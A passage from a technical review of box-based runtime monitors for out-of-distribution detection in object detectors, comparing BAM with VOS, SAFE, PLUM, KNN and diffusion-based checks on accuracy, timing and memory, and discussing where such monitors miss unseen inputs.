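4. Enlarge the boxes until the monitor accepts 95% of ID detections.

The first three steps closely follow *Outside the Box*, except that Henzinger and colleagues kept adding clusters until the improvement fell below a threshold. The fourth step uses a target acceptance rate instead of a stretch factor chosen by the engineer.

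To find the right enlargement, the engineer needs to know how far each vector lies outside the boxes. Suppose a box B has the range [aᵢ, bᵢ] for neuron i, and the engineer widens every range by the same buffer. The smallest buffer that brings the vector v into the box is

distance(v, B) = maxᵢ max(aᵢ − vᵢ, 0, vᵢ − bᵢ)

The inner maximum is the gap between a neuron's value and its range, or zero if the value lies inside the range. The outer maximum is the largest such gap across all neurons. If a class has several boxes, its distance is the distance to the nearest one.

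For the rejected vector (0.20, 0.24) in the two-neuron example from *Outside the Box*, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.21, so the distance is 0.21. With 1,000 ID detections, the engineer would use the 950th smallest distance as the buffer, and the monitor would accept at least 950 of those detections.

*BAM* describes the detections the engineer uses here only as "the in-distribution dataset", without specifying whether they come from training, validation or test images. If the same detections were used to build the boxes, the boxes need no enlargement. If they come from the test set, the monitor accepts 95% of the test detections by construction, as FPR95 requires, and the false-alarm rate on new images remains unknown.

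At runtime, the monitor checks each detection as it would a classifier's prediction. If it rejects one, the system changes the label to "OoD" and keeps the other detections in the image.

### VOS, the main rival

Wu, He and colleagues mainly compare their method with Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du, Wang and colleagues published in 2022. The VOS paper also set up the benchmark that most later work uses.

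VOS is meant to train a detector to recognize unknown objects without any examples of them. During training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each known class, draws random vectors from each Gaussian, and keeps only very unlikely ones, which lie at the edges of the class. These "virtual outliers" stand in for unknown objects. An extra term in the training objective teaches the detector to separate them from real objects by their energy, a score computed from the logits. At runtime, the monitor compares this score with a threshold.

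If cars seen from behind and cars seen from the side form two separate clouds, a single Gaussian also covers the space between them, so VOS is unlikely to place outliers there. BAM can put a separate box around each cloud.

VOS also requires retraining, which changes the detector. An engineer who has already tested a detector for a safety case would have to repeat those tests on the retrained one. With BAM, the detections stay the same, and the monitor only filters them.

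### BAM compared with VOS

Wu, He and colleagues used KITTI and BDD100K as known data. For each, they tested three backbones on three sets of OoD images, which gives 18 comparisons. BAM had a lower FPR95 than VOS in 16 of them and a higher one in the other two.

The results for BDD100K with the ResNet-101 backbone are among the clearest.

| OoD set | FPR95, BAM | FPR95, VOS | Difference in percentage points | Relative reduction |
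|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.41% | 37.27% | 13.86 | 37% |
| Second | 8.52% | 21.26% | 12.74 | 60% |
| Third | 32.47% | 45.70% | 13.23 | 29% |

The paper describes margins of "more than 10%", which fits the relative reductions, but only 7 of the 18 differences exceed 10 percentage points. The distinction matters most when both rates are low. A fall from 10% to 8.9% is a relative reduction of 11%, but only about one fewer miss per hundred hallucinations.

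BAM's advantage is consistent enough that it probably doesn't depend on one backbone or one OoD set. It is less clear how strong a baseline VOS is. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis that found VOS's advantage over other methods largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The usual benchmark takes them from different datasets.

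FPR95 also doesn't measure how many hallucinations a detector produces, which retraining can change. Suppose one detector produces 1,000 hallucinations and its monitor accepts 30% of them, while a retrained detector produces 500 and its monitor accepts 50%. The second system has a worse FPR95 but passes on 250 hallucinations instead of 300. For a car, the number of hallucinations that reach the braking system matters more than FPR95.

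### Cluster density and the link to nearest neighbours

Wu, He and colleagues also varied the monitored layer and the cluster density. Their table does not support their claim about the first of the two fully connected layers, so the paper provides no reliable rule for choosing between the two layers.

The density affects BAM differently from how the number of clusters affected *Outside the Box*, where more clusters meant fewer misses but more false alarms. BAM always enlarges its boxes until they accept 95% of ID detections, so smaller clusters lead to a larger buffer instead of more false alarms. Smaller clusters exclude more of the empty space inside a class, but the larger buffer includes more of the space around it, so whether misses decrease depends on where the unknown objects lie.

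At one extreme of the density setting, BAM has one cluster per class and uses a single enlarged box for each class. At the other, each training vector has its own cluster, so every box shrinks to a point, and a fixed buffer turns it into a small cube around that vector. The monitor then accepts a detection if it is close enough to any training vector of its class, which makes it a nearest-neighbour method. With many clusters, BAM is therefore a compressed nearest-neighbour monitor, because it stores boxes instead of every training vector.

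This suggests that BAM and nearest-neighbour monitors should often perform about equally well. A comparison on a different kind of detector partly supports this.

### One-stage detectors

YOLO detectors work in one stage. The network divides the image into a grid, and each cell directly predicts the class and position of nearby objects. This makes the detectors fast, but they have no region proposals with separate feature vectors, so an engineer has to decide which neuron values belong to a detection.

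*BAM* suggests using one monitor for each grid cell. Each monitor would learn what the network normally computes in its part of the image, but the training data would be split among many monitors. A 13 × 13 grid has 169 cells, so a class with 10,000 training objects would have an average of 59 per cell, which is too few for tight boxes around hundreds of neurons. Objects are also unevenly spread. In driving images, hardly any cars appear near the top, and the monitor for a cell with no cars in the training data would reject every car detected there, including a real one at the crest of a hill.

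He et al. applied BAM to YOLOv10. Their definitions pair each detection with the feature vector that produced its rectangle, but they do not say which layer is monitored or whether the cells share one monitor. A shared monitor would avoid the problem of having too little data for each cell.

They compared BAM with six other filters, including KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training vectors. The table gives the FPR95 for four of the seven filters. The first row uses the original detector. The other rows use detectors that were trained further to suppress hallucinations, so their monitors had to detect the hallucinations that remained.

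| Known data | OoD images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | BAM | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 72% | 85% | 53% | 54% |
| PASCAL-VOC | near | 79% | 71% | 60% | 61% |
| PASCAL-VOC | far | 72% | 75% | 67% | 69% |
| BDD100K | near | 83% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| BDD100K | far | 82% | 85% | 79% | 70% |

He and colleagues conclude that KNN is slightly better than BAM. The two are almost level on PASCAL-VOC, where BAM leads by about two detections in each of the second and third rows. On BDD100K, KNN leads by 9 or 10 percentage points, but each test has only around 140 hallucinations, so the difference is 13 or 14 detections. The evidence for KNN is thin, though KNN does better in both tests on driving data.

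The paper is inconsistent about which filter reduced the original BDD100K detector's hallucinations on near OoD images from 708 to 297. The table lists this as the effect of KNN, but the text at one point attributes it to BAM.

BAM's rates are much higher here than on Faster R-CNN, where its FPR95 on BDD100K with ResNet-101 was between 9% and 32%. The detector, the OoD images and the extra training all differ, so the gap does not show that box monitors work less well with YOLO. According to He and colleagues, mislabelled test images account for part of the poor performance. Even so, a car needs other protection against hallucinations if its monitor accepts more than half of them.

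### Gaussian intervals in detectors

Before BAM, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2023) monitored neuron ranges in object detectors. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* extended their Gaussian intervals from classifiers to networks that identify and locate several objects.

Single extreme values have little effect on the intervals. This could help in a detector, whose training objects include many odd cases, such as a car with only a wheel visible at the edge of the image. But the intervals still ignore correlations between neurons.

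Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later addressed this by combining the Gaussian approach with the clusters of *Outside the Box*.

### SAFE

In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) also left the detector unchanged but trained a second, much smaller network to recognize suspicious detections. The smaller network takes its input from layers in the backbone, before the detector classifies the object.

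SAFE uses layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalization. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalization rescales values using averages from the training data. Those averages are wrong for OoD inputs, so the rescaled values can be abnormally high. ResNet-50 has four such layers. For each detection, SAFE cuts the matching region out of all four layers' feature maps, reduces each region to a vector and joins the vectors into one.

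The small network needs examples of both normal and abnormal detections. Wilson and colleagues made the abnormal ones by altering the training images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J is the detector's error and ∇ₓJ is the direction in which changing the pixels increases that error fastest. The formula changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, to increase the error. The small network then learns to tell detections in altered images from those in clean ones. An engineer who uses SAFE therefore assumes that unknown objects disturb the backbone in a similar way to altered pixels.

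Wilson and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.7% on one test with OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection, compared with 48.3% for the best earlier method. Lee and colleagues later ran SAFE and several other methods on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The table gives the FPR95 for six methods, with Lee and colleagues' own method in the last row.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
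|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72% | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 98% | 57% | 59% |
| KNN | 60% | 61% | 43% | 39% |
| VOS | 46% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| SAFE | 51% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 44% | 29% | 24% | 14% |

Each column names the known data first and the OoD images second. BAM was not part of the comparison.

SAFE looks excellent in three of the four columns, but Lee and colleagues found that much of this performance comes from the images rather than the objects. They placed rectangles on empty patches of background in the known and the OoD images. A monitor that evaluates objects should not distinguish the known patches from the OoD ones, so its AUROC should be 50%. SAFE's AUROC was up to 44 points away from 50%, while the other methods in the table stayed within 27 points.

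A second check used known objects from MS-COCO photographs too, so that known and unknown objects came from the same source. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points from about 79% in the ordinary test, leaving it with little or no ability to recognize unknown objects. For VOS, KNN and PLUM, the AUROC changed by 2 points or less. A car's camera captures familiar and unfamiliar objects in the same style of image, so the second check is closer to real use than the benchmark.

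### Comparing detections of the same size

PLUM, the monitor Lee and colleagues built for their box-conditional hypothesis testing, solves a problem that affects any monitor that applies one threshold to all detections, although PLUM itself contains no boxes of neuron values.

A small or partly hidden object gives the network less information, so its feature vector may look unusual even if its class is well known. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example. Small known objects have an average distance of 10 from the training data, and large known objects have an average distance of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects of each size are on average 2 farther away. Within each size, the distance separates known from unknown objects with an AUROC of 92%. If the monitor ignores size, the AUROC drops to 71%, because nearly every small known object is farther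 from the training data than any large unknown one.

PLUM avoids this by grouping detections by size and contact with the edge of the image. For a rectangle with width w and height h in pixels, the size level is

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋

with results below 2 raised to 2 and results above 5 lowered to 5. A rectangle of 224 × 224 pixels has level 4, and one of 112 × 112 has level 3. Each of the four levels has two groups, which makes eight in total.

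For each detection, PLUM averages the output of the last backbone stage over the rectangle into a vector of 2,048 values and scales it to length 1. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, corrects it for any remaining effect of size within the group, and ranks the result among known detections from the same group. The giraffe that the detector took for a horse received a rank of 0.002, meaning that almost no known detection in its group was as unusual, while a real horse received 0.92.

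Grouping raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0% on PASCAL-VOC, but only from 94.4% to 96.3% on BDD100K. With a different detector, Deformable DETR, grouping lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4%. Lee and colleagues traced this drop to detections at the edge of the image. Only 2.7% of the known detections touched the edge, compared with about a third of the unknown ones. A monitor without groups could therefore score well partly by rejecting anything at the edge, which on the road would include real cars entering the picture.

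The same grouping would work with BAM. An engineer could choose a separate buffer for each group. The boxes themselves would not change.

### Which layer of the detector to read

PLUM and BAM monitor different parts of the detector. Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's distance to several layers of Faster R-CNN and measured the average AUROC over the two OoD sets, with and without groups.

| Layer | PASCAL-VOC, no groups | PASCAL-VOC, groups | BDD100K, no groups | BDD100K, groups |
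|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last backbone stage | 74.2% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 54.7% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 88.2% |
| Second fully connected layer | 58.5% | 65.0% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Logits | 78.0% | 76.9% | 86.8% | 84.1% |

The fully connected layers, which produce the 1,024-value vectors, do badly on PASCAL-VOC even with groups. Lee and colleagues explain that these layers serve only to tell the known classes apart, so they don't need to preserve the features that make an unknown object different. For example, a giraffe differs from a horse in many ways that don't help distinguish horses from cars.

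The fully connected layers are also sensitive to the rectangle's position. When Lee and colleagues shifted the rectangles at random, the AUROC of the standard Mahalanobis monitor, which uses the second of these layers, fell by 8 to 16 points, while PLUM's fell by at most 0.6.

BAM probably gets more out of these layers than the table suggests, because the table covers only one kind of distance and BAM with many clusters behaves much like KNN. KNN normally uses the second fully connected layer too, but it does not treat each class as a single cluster. In the FPR95 comparison on PASCAL-VOC, KNN accepted about 60% of the hallucinations, while the standard Mahalanobis monitor accepted 97% or more. In the YOLO tests on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, BAM and KNN also did far better than the Mahalanobis distance.

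Building BAM's boxes on the last backbone stage might improve BAM further. The feature vector would have 2,048 values instead of 1,024, so tight boxes would need about twice as many training objects for the same bound on false alarms. But the detector already computes these values.

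## Computing time and memory

The network already computes the feature vector, so a box monitor only needs extra memory to store the bounds and extra time to compare values with them. A single box needs very little of either, but a monitor for an object detector may store thousands of boxes and check many detections in each image.

### Counting comparisons and bytes

Checking a vector with d values against one box takes at most 2d comparisons, one for each bound. If a class has k boxes and the image contains n detections of that class, the monitor makes at most

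2 × d × k × n

comparisons. The largest monitor for which *BAM* reports a running time has 7,000 boxes for the class "car" in BDD100K, and each feature vector has 1,024 values. These boxes have 2 × 1,024 × 7,000 bounds, or about 14.3 million. At four bytes per bound, they take up 57 MB.

One detected car therefore needs up to 14.3 million comparisons. The monitor only has to check the final detections. An average BDD100K image has about 21 of these, so it needs at most about 300 million comparisons, even if every detection is a car. Checking all of the roughly 1,000 region proposals that Faster R-CNN produces per image against every car box would take up to 14.3 billion.

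Wu, He and colleagues cap the number of boxes at 10,000 per class to keep the monitor fast enough for real-time use, although no class in their tests needed more than 8,000. At that cap, the boxes for ten classes would take up 819 MB, about a tenth of the memory on the 8 GB graphics card they used. Rare classes, such as trains, need far fewer boxes.

Tripling the target density, the number of vectors per cluster, cuts the number of boxes, the memory and the maximum number of comparisons to a third. When Wu, He and colleagues varied the density from 100 to 300 in one test, the FPR95 changed little. Henzinger and colleagues point out that usually only some of a layer's neurons are relevant to a given class. Monitoring only those neurons would reduce memory and computing time further, but they did not test this.

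### Memory compared with other monitors

The memory needed to store a box does not depend on how many training vectors it encloses. However, the number of boxes may grow with the dataset, as it does in BAM up to a cap.

A nearest-neighbour monitor such as KNN stores the training vectors themselves. A box takes up as much space as two vectors, so boxes that each replace 100 vectors need a fiftieth of the memory. At that density, 7,000 boxes would replace the feature vectors of 700,000 cars and take up 57 MB instead of 2.9 GB. KNN detected unknown objects about as well as BAM or better in the YOLO tests, so the memory saving is one of the main reasons to prefer boxes.

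A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance can need even less memory. If all classes share one covariance matrix, the matrix for 1,024 neurons has about a million entries and takes up 4.2 MB. Multiplying a vector by this matrix takes about a million multiplications, roughly as many operations as checking 512 boxes. A monitor with a few dozen boxes per class therefore needs less computation than one based on Mahalanobis distance, but a monitor with 7,000 boxes may not.

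### How a program can save time

A program can stop checking a box at the first value outside its range, and it can accept the prediction as soon as it finds a box that contains the vector, without checking the rest.

If a box does not fit and each neuron's value has an independent 10% chance of falling outside the box's range for that neuron, the program rules out the box after checking ten neurons on average. Checking 7,000 such boxes then takes about 140,000 comparisons instead of 14.3 million.

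Checking only the boxes of the predicted class saves more time when there are many classes, but it can make detection worse. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested a version of their monitor that computes an anomaly score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's class probabilities. On ImageNet-1k, this lowered the FPR95 for far OoD images from 34.8% to 22.4%. With about 1,300 training images per class, their rule gives each class about 36 boxes, so computing the average requires checking about 36,000 boxes instead of 36. Skipping classes with a negligible probability would avoid many of these checks.

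Their monitor also can't rule out a box at the first violation, because its score is the number of violations. It can stop checking a box only once the count exceeds the lowest count found so far.

A graphics processor (GPU) saves time by making many comparisons at once, because no comparison depends on another's result. Reading the bounds from memory can then take longer than comparing them. On a device that reads 25 GB per second, reading 57 MB takes 2.3 ms. A program that rereads all the bounds for each of 21 cars would take 48 ms for reading alone. A better program reads each bound once and compares it with all 21 vectors.

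### Measured times

*BAM* gives average times for Faster R-CNN with and without the monitor on an Nvidia RTX A4000 with 8 GB of memory.

| Known data | Without monitor | With monitor | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 40.8 ms | 41.1 ms | 0.3 ms (0.7%) |
| BDD100K, 7,000 "car" boxes | 85.4 ms | 94.4 ms | 9.0 ms (10.5%) |

The paper's introduction instead gives an overhead of 1.65%, which matches neither measurement, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper reports BDD100K times per image and KITTI times "per detection instance". The KITTI times are probably per image too, since an image with ten objects would otherwise take about 0.4 seconds.

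Wu, He and colleagues conclude that the monitor does not significantly affect real-time performance, but that depends on the deadline for each frame. A camera that takes ten frames per second leaves 100 ms to process each one. On BDD100K, the detector alone finishes with 14.6 ms to spare, and the monitor uses 9 ms of that.

Henzinger and colleagues ran their monitor on a laptop with a four-core 2.2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, checking boxes one after another. The table shows the average times over their networks. The last column is the running time per test input.

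| Dataset | Neurons | Clustering | Creating boxes | Running on all test inputs | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 283 | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s | 0.21 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 602 | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s | 0.44 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 826 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s | 0.56 ms |
| GTSRB | 84 | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s | 0.73 ms |

For the first three datasets, the time per input grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons, as expected from the number of comparisons. The paper does not explain why the traffic-sign monitor takes the longest per input even though it reads the fewest neurons, but something other than the number of neurons must account for most of that time.

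The alternatives took much longer on MNIST. Octagons took 121 seconds. The Boolean abstraction took 17 seconds for a layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory at 84.

The reported construction times are 8 seconds for the boxes and 48 seconds for the Boolean abstraction. The 8 seconds appear to leave out the clustering, which took 158.8 seconds, so the box monitor probably took longer to build overall. The difference matters little for a finished product, because engineers build the monitor before they deploy it.

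The most recent timing of a box monitor comes from Yahiaoui and colleagues, who used CIFAR-100. The network took 4 seconds to process the test data, and computing the anomaly score took another 0.8 seconds, adding 20%. If the test set had the usual 10,000 images, the score took 0.08 ms per image. They do not name the hardware alongside these figures, and the scoring time covers only the score for the predicted class.

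Building the monitor took 60 seconds. Running the network on the training data took 46 seconds and clustering took 14, while computing the bounds took less than 0.1. The clustering method would be hard to use on a very large class, because it normally compares every pair of vectors. A class of 500 images has about 125,000 pairs, but a class of 700,000 cars has about 245 billion, and storing a four-byte distance for each pair would take almost a terabyte.

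Many other monitors that need only one pass through the network are also fast. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) timed the methods in PyTorch-OOD, a library of OoD detectors, and most took at most a few milliseconds per sample. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose boxes over other single-pass methods, but a much stronger reason to choose them over methods that run the network several times.

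### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times on one input, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the prediction is uncertain. A deep ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks instead.

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computing time of deep ensembles and dropout grows linearly with the number of passes. A deep ensemble also has to store every network. Ten full dropout passes through the BDD100K detector in *BAM* would take about 854 ms per image, compared with 94.4 ms for one pass and the box monitor. Repeating only the layers after the first dropout layer can reduce this time.

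Measured times vary with the implementation. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* compares several methods on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. The unmodified detector processed about 750 frames per second, an ensemble fewer than 600, and Monte Carlo dropout about 200. If the detector handled one image at a time, each image took about 1.3 ms with the unmodified detector, at least 1.7 ms with the ensemble and about 5 ms with Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble slowed detection far less than running several full passes in a row would, but a car's computer is unlikely to have as much spare capacity as an A100.

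The extra passes also show how much the predicted position and size of an object vary, while a box monitor only accepts or rejects the detection. *GroupEnsemble* gets this information in one pass from DETR, a family of transformer-based detectors that use a set of learned queries to search for objects. It runs several independent sets of queries in parallel on the same image features, so the computationally heavy step of extracting the features happens only once.

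### Checking objects with a diffusion model

A second model can examine the image itself instead of the detector's neurons. *Detecting Out of Distribution Objects through Class Conditioned Inpainting* (2026) describes such a monitor, RONIN. It covers most of a detected object and uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to fill the gap with an object of the predicted class. Two further models then compare the original object, the new one and the label. If the detector has labelled a giraffe as a horse, the diffusion model generates a horse, which should look quite different from the giraffe.

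The method's supplementary material gives average times per image. The table shows four of the settings, with PASCAL-VOC as the known data. The main experiments ran on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti.

| Diffusion model | Steps | Time per image | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20 | 2.86 s | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 20 | 0.83 s | 25.8% | 18.9% |
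| Stable Diffusion 2 | 5 | 0.19 s | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| InstaFlow | 1 | 0.03 s | 31.3% | 25.7% |

The default setting, Stable Diffusion 2 with 20 steps, takes about 90 times as long as the 9 ms that BAM added on BDD100K, though the two were measured on different GPUs and images. Using 5 steps instead of 20 cuts the time by more than three quarters and lets through only slightly more unknown objects. InstaFlow would fit within the 100 ms between frames of a camera running at ten frames per second if the detector left enough of that time.

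The slow settings detect more. In the main experiments on PASCAL-VOC, RONIN had an FPR95 of 25% and 19% on the two OoD sets, compared with 48% and 55% for VOS. According to the paper, current diffusion models limit real-time use, so it recommends the method for offline work such as analysing recorded images. An engineer could use it to examine the detections that a box monitor rejected during a drive.

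### Why average times are not enough

A car's perception system has to meet its deadline on every frame, so its designers need an upper limit on the time each frame takes. The timings above are all averages or totals, which don't show whether rare frames take much longer.

Engineers can cap the number of comparisons in a box check by limiting the number of boxes and detections. If the detector reports at most 100 objects per image and no class has more than 7,000 boxes, the maximum is about 1.4 billion comparisons per image. Engineers can plan for this maximum without knowing which unknown objects the car will meet.

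Stopping early reduces the average time but not the maximum. When the program checks boxes in order, it can accept a known car as soon as it finds a box that contains the feature vector. To reject an unknown object that the detector calls a car, it must check all 7,000 boxes. Rejections therefore tend to take longest, and they are also the cases in which the system needs time for a fallback. A timing test with only known objects can underestimate the maximum time. A GPU program that always makes every comparison may be slower on average, but its running time varies less.

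RONIN's worst-case running time is further from its average because it redraws all objects of the same predicted class together, using one run per class. An image with all ten BDD100K classes needs ten runs, while an image with only cars needs one.

GPU times are also easy to measure wrongly, because a program can continue before the GPU has finished its work. *TaskGuard* (2026), which assesses restored versions of noisy images for an object detector, avoids this error by waiting for the GPU to finish before and after each timed operation. Its benchmark also makes five warm-up runs. On an RTX A4000, the check added 136.1 ms to a detector that took 26.7 ms, an increase of about 510% over the detector alone but 20% over the detector and image restoration together. A percentage such as BAM's 1.65% is therefore hard to interpret without the times used to calculate it.

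Even a careful benchmark gives only the longest time observed in the test. If 10,000 independent frames all meet the deadline, the calculation used earlier for false alarms still allows up to about 11 late frames an hour at ten frames per second. In addition, consecutive frames are not independent, and a processor may slow down as it heats up.

### Embedded hardware

There appear to be no published timings from 2025 or 2026 of a box monitor on embedded hardware, the small, low-power computers built into vehicles and robots. The closest evidence comes from other software on the Jetson Nano, an embedded computer that many robots use.

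*Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) timed a different kind of OoD detector there, on a sequence of 1,000 images. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) ran YOLO detectors without a monitor and found that they never used more than 44% of the GPU. That suggests the GPU has room for a box monitor, but the monitor might still not finish on time, because it can start only after the YOLO detector has computed the feature vectors, and reading the bounds may compete with other programs for access to memory.

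A worst-case test on such a device would use an image with the maximum number of detections, all assigned to the class with the most boxes. Every feature vector would fall outside every box, but only at the last neuron checked, so the program could not stop early.

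## Where box monitors miss unseen inputs

An engineer who trusts a silent box monitor relies on three premises:

1. An unfamiliar input produces unfamiliar neuron values.
2. Every vector inside a box resembles known data.
3. The monitor checks every object in the scene.

None of the three holds in general, so an unknown object may not cause an alarm, and silence doesn't guarantee that the network is dealing with things it knows. *Outside the Box*, by Henzinger and colleagues, acknowledges that a vector inside a box may still come from a different class, and suggests running a second detector in parallel to catch new objects that land there.

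### New objects with familiar features

The monitor in *Outside the Box* relies on different classes producing different neuron values near the output. Training encourages these differences among the known classes, because the network has to tell them apart, but it doesn't encourage them between a new class and the known ones.

The two-neuron network from *Outside the Box* shows that an input far from the training data can produce the same features as a training input. Its hidden neurons compute max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) and max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂). The training input (0.8, 0.1) and the distant input (20, −9.5) both produce the feature vector (0, 0.30), because ReLU sets the first neuron to zero in both cases and the second neuron's weighted sum is the same. The network assigns both inputs to class B, and the monitor accepts both. Since their feature vectors are identical, no monitor that reads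 only this layer could distinguish them.

This effect is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it in networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is low near its training data and high elsewhere. If the network maps ID and OoD inputs to the same features, the Gaussian process assigns low uncertainty to both, and a box accepts both for the same reason.

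Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the effect with real photographs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it images of dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped with those of the cats. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

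A poor result for one distance doesn't prove that ID and OoD inputs have the same features, since another shape might separate them. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the best result that any feature-based monitor could achieve. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and, for each OoD set, trained a linear classifier on feature vectors from both ID and OoD images. A real monitor never has those OoD images in advance, but even with them the classifier could not clearly separate ImageNet from the harder OoD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong because a union of boxes can follow a curved boundary that a linear classifier cannot.

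They also found that only a few directions in feature space help detect a particular OoD set. Keeping only the most useful ones raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis monitor by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that worked best for a set of unseen ImageNet-like classes made the monitor worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. An engineer who doesn't know which unknown objects will appear can't choose the directions beforehand.

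Box monitors probably have the same problem. *BAM* uses the same buffer for all neurons, so a few neurons whose values vary a lot on known objects can make the buffer large for all the others, including the one that would have revealed the new object.

### Networks trained on one kind of image

Feature collapse should be especially severe when all the training images are of one kind, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, explain this by splitting an image x into domain features x_d, which show that it is a tissue image at all, and class features x_y, which show what type of tissue it is. They model training as minimizing

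I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where z is the feature vector, y is the class label and β is a weight. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes everything the feature vector retains about the image, and the second rewards what it reveals about the class. All the training images share the same domain, so information about the domain adds to the penalty without helping to predict the class. The optimal feature vector therefore has

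I(x_d; z) = 0

which means that it retains nothing about the domain.

The proof assumes that domain and class features are independent and that training discards all the information it can. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training may discard less. They also infer the lost information from how badly detectors perform, rather than measuring it directly. For the colon images, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on two thirds of the tissue classes and treated the rest as unseen. The table gives the FPR95 of several detectors. The last column is the average over eight datasets from other domains, including the X-rays and the digits.

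| Detector | Unseen tissue classes | Chest X-rays | MNIST digits | All other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59% | 3% | 38% | 53% |
| ReAct | 39% | 41% | 46% | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 41% | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| KNN | 40% | 12% | 27% | 13% |
| KNN on DINOv2 features | 67% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 filter, then KNN | 42% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

ReAct limits unusually high neuron values before computing a score from the logits. (The paper's abstract gives 53% as a result for MNIST alone, but this is the average over all eight datasets.)

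Handwritten digits look nothing like colon tissue, yet KNN accepts 27% of them when it uses the fine-tuned network's features. Yang and colleagues did not test a box monitor, but one that uses the same features would probably have trouble rejecting the digits too.

The last two rows show a partial remedy. DINOv2 learned from a wide variety of images, and Yang and colleagues use it without fine-tuning, so its features still distinguish tissue from digits. Their filter rejects an image if its DINOv2 features are too far from those of the training images, and passes the rest to the usual detector. Adding the filter to KNN reduced the average FPR95 over ten datasets from 25.8% to 2.5% for other domains, but it stayed at 64% for unseen classes within the same domain. The filter would therefore help little with an unfamiliar type of vehicle on an ordinary road, since that is an unseen class within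 the same domain.

### Why features are still worth monitoring

Training can prevent feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares the density of known data around the feature vectors of ID and OoD inputs. The two sets of densities overlapped in an ordinary network but not in one whose training regularized the feature space. Two inputs with the same feature vector must have the same density, so the lack of overlap shows that no collapse occurred for that OoD set. However, engineers have to train the network this way from the start, so the method doesn't help with a finished detector.

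Even an ordinary feature vector contains more information than the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits depend only on the part of the vector that the classifier uses, so a method that reads only the logits cannot detect an OoD input with confident logits. For example, the small steering network used earlier computes s = v₁ − v₂ + 1, so (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give s = 2. A monitor that reads only s cannot distinguish them, but the box [2, 5] × [1, 4] rejects (12, 11).

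This advantage depends on the network. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, the performance of feature-based detectors differed more between convolutional networks and transformers than that of any other type of detector. An engineer who replaces the network should therefore retest the box monitor, even if the classes and training data stay the same.

### Empty corners

In feature collapse, new inputs have features that look like known ones. Boxes also accept feature vectors unlike any in the training data, as in the earlier two-dimensional example with training vectors along a diagonal. This second problem grows quickly with the number of neurons.

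In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng and colleagues studied the corners of boxes, where every neuron's value is within a neuron-specific buffer δ of its lower or upper bound. They call a corner supported if at least one training vector lies in it and unsupported otherwise.

A box for d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, and k boxes have k × 2ᵈ. With 40 neurons, one box has about 1.1 trillion corners, as many as there are on/off patterns, so the MNIST training images leave almost all of them empty. The monitor accepts inputs in these empty corners, even though there is no training data there to indicate what the network will do.

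Cheng and colleagues can't test a trillion corners, so they look for the ones farthest from the training data. They first turn each feature vector into a binary string. With three bits per neuron, the code is

- 000 if the value is close to the lower bound
- 001 if it is in the lower half of the space between the two border zones
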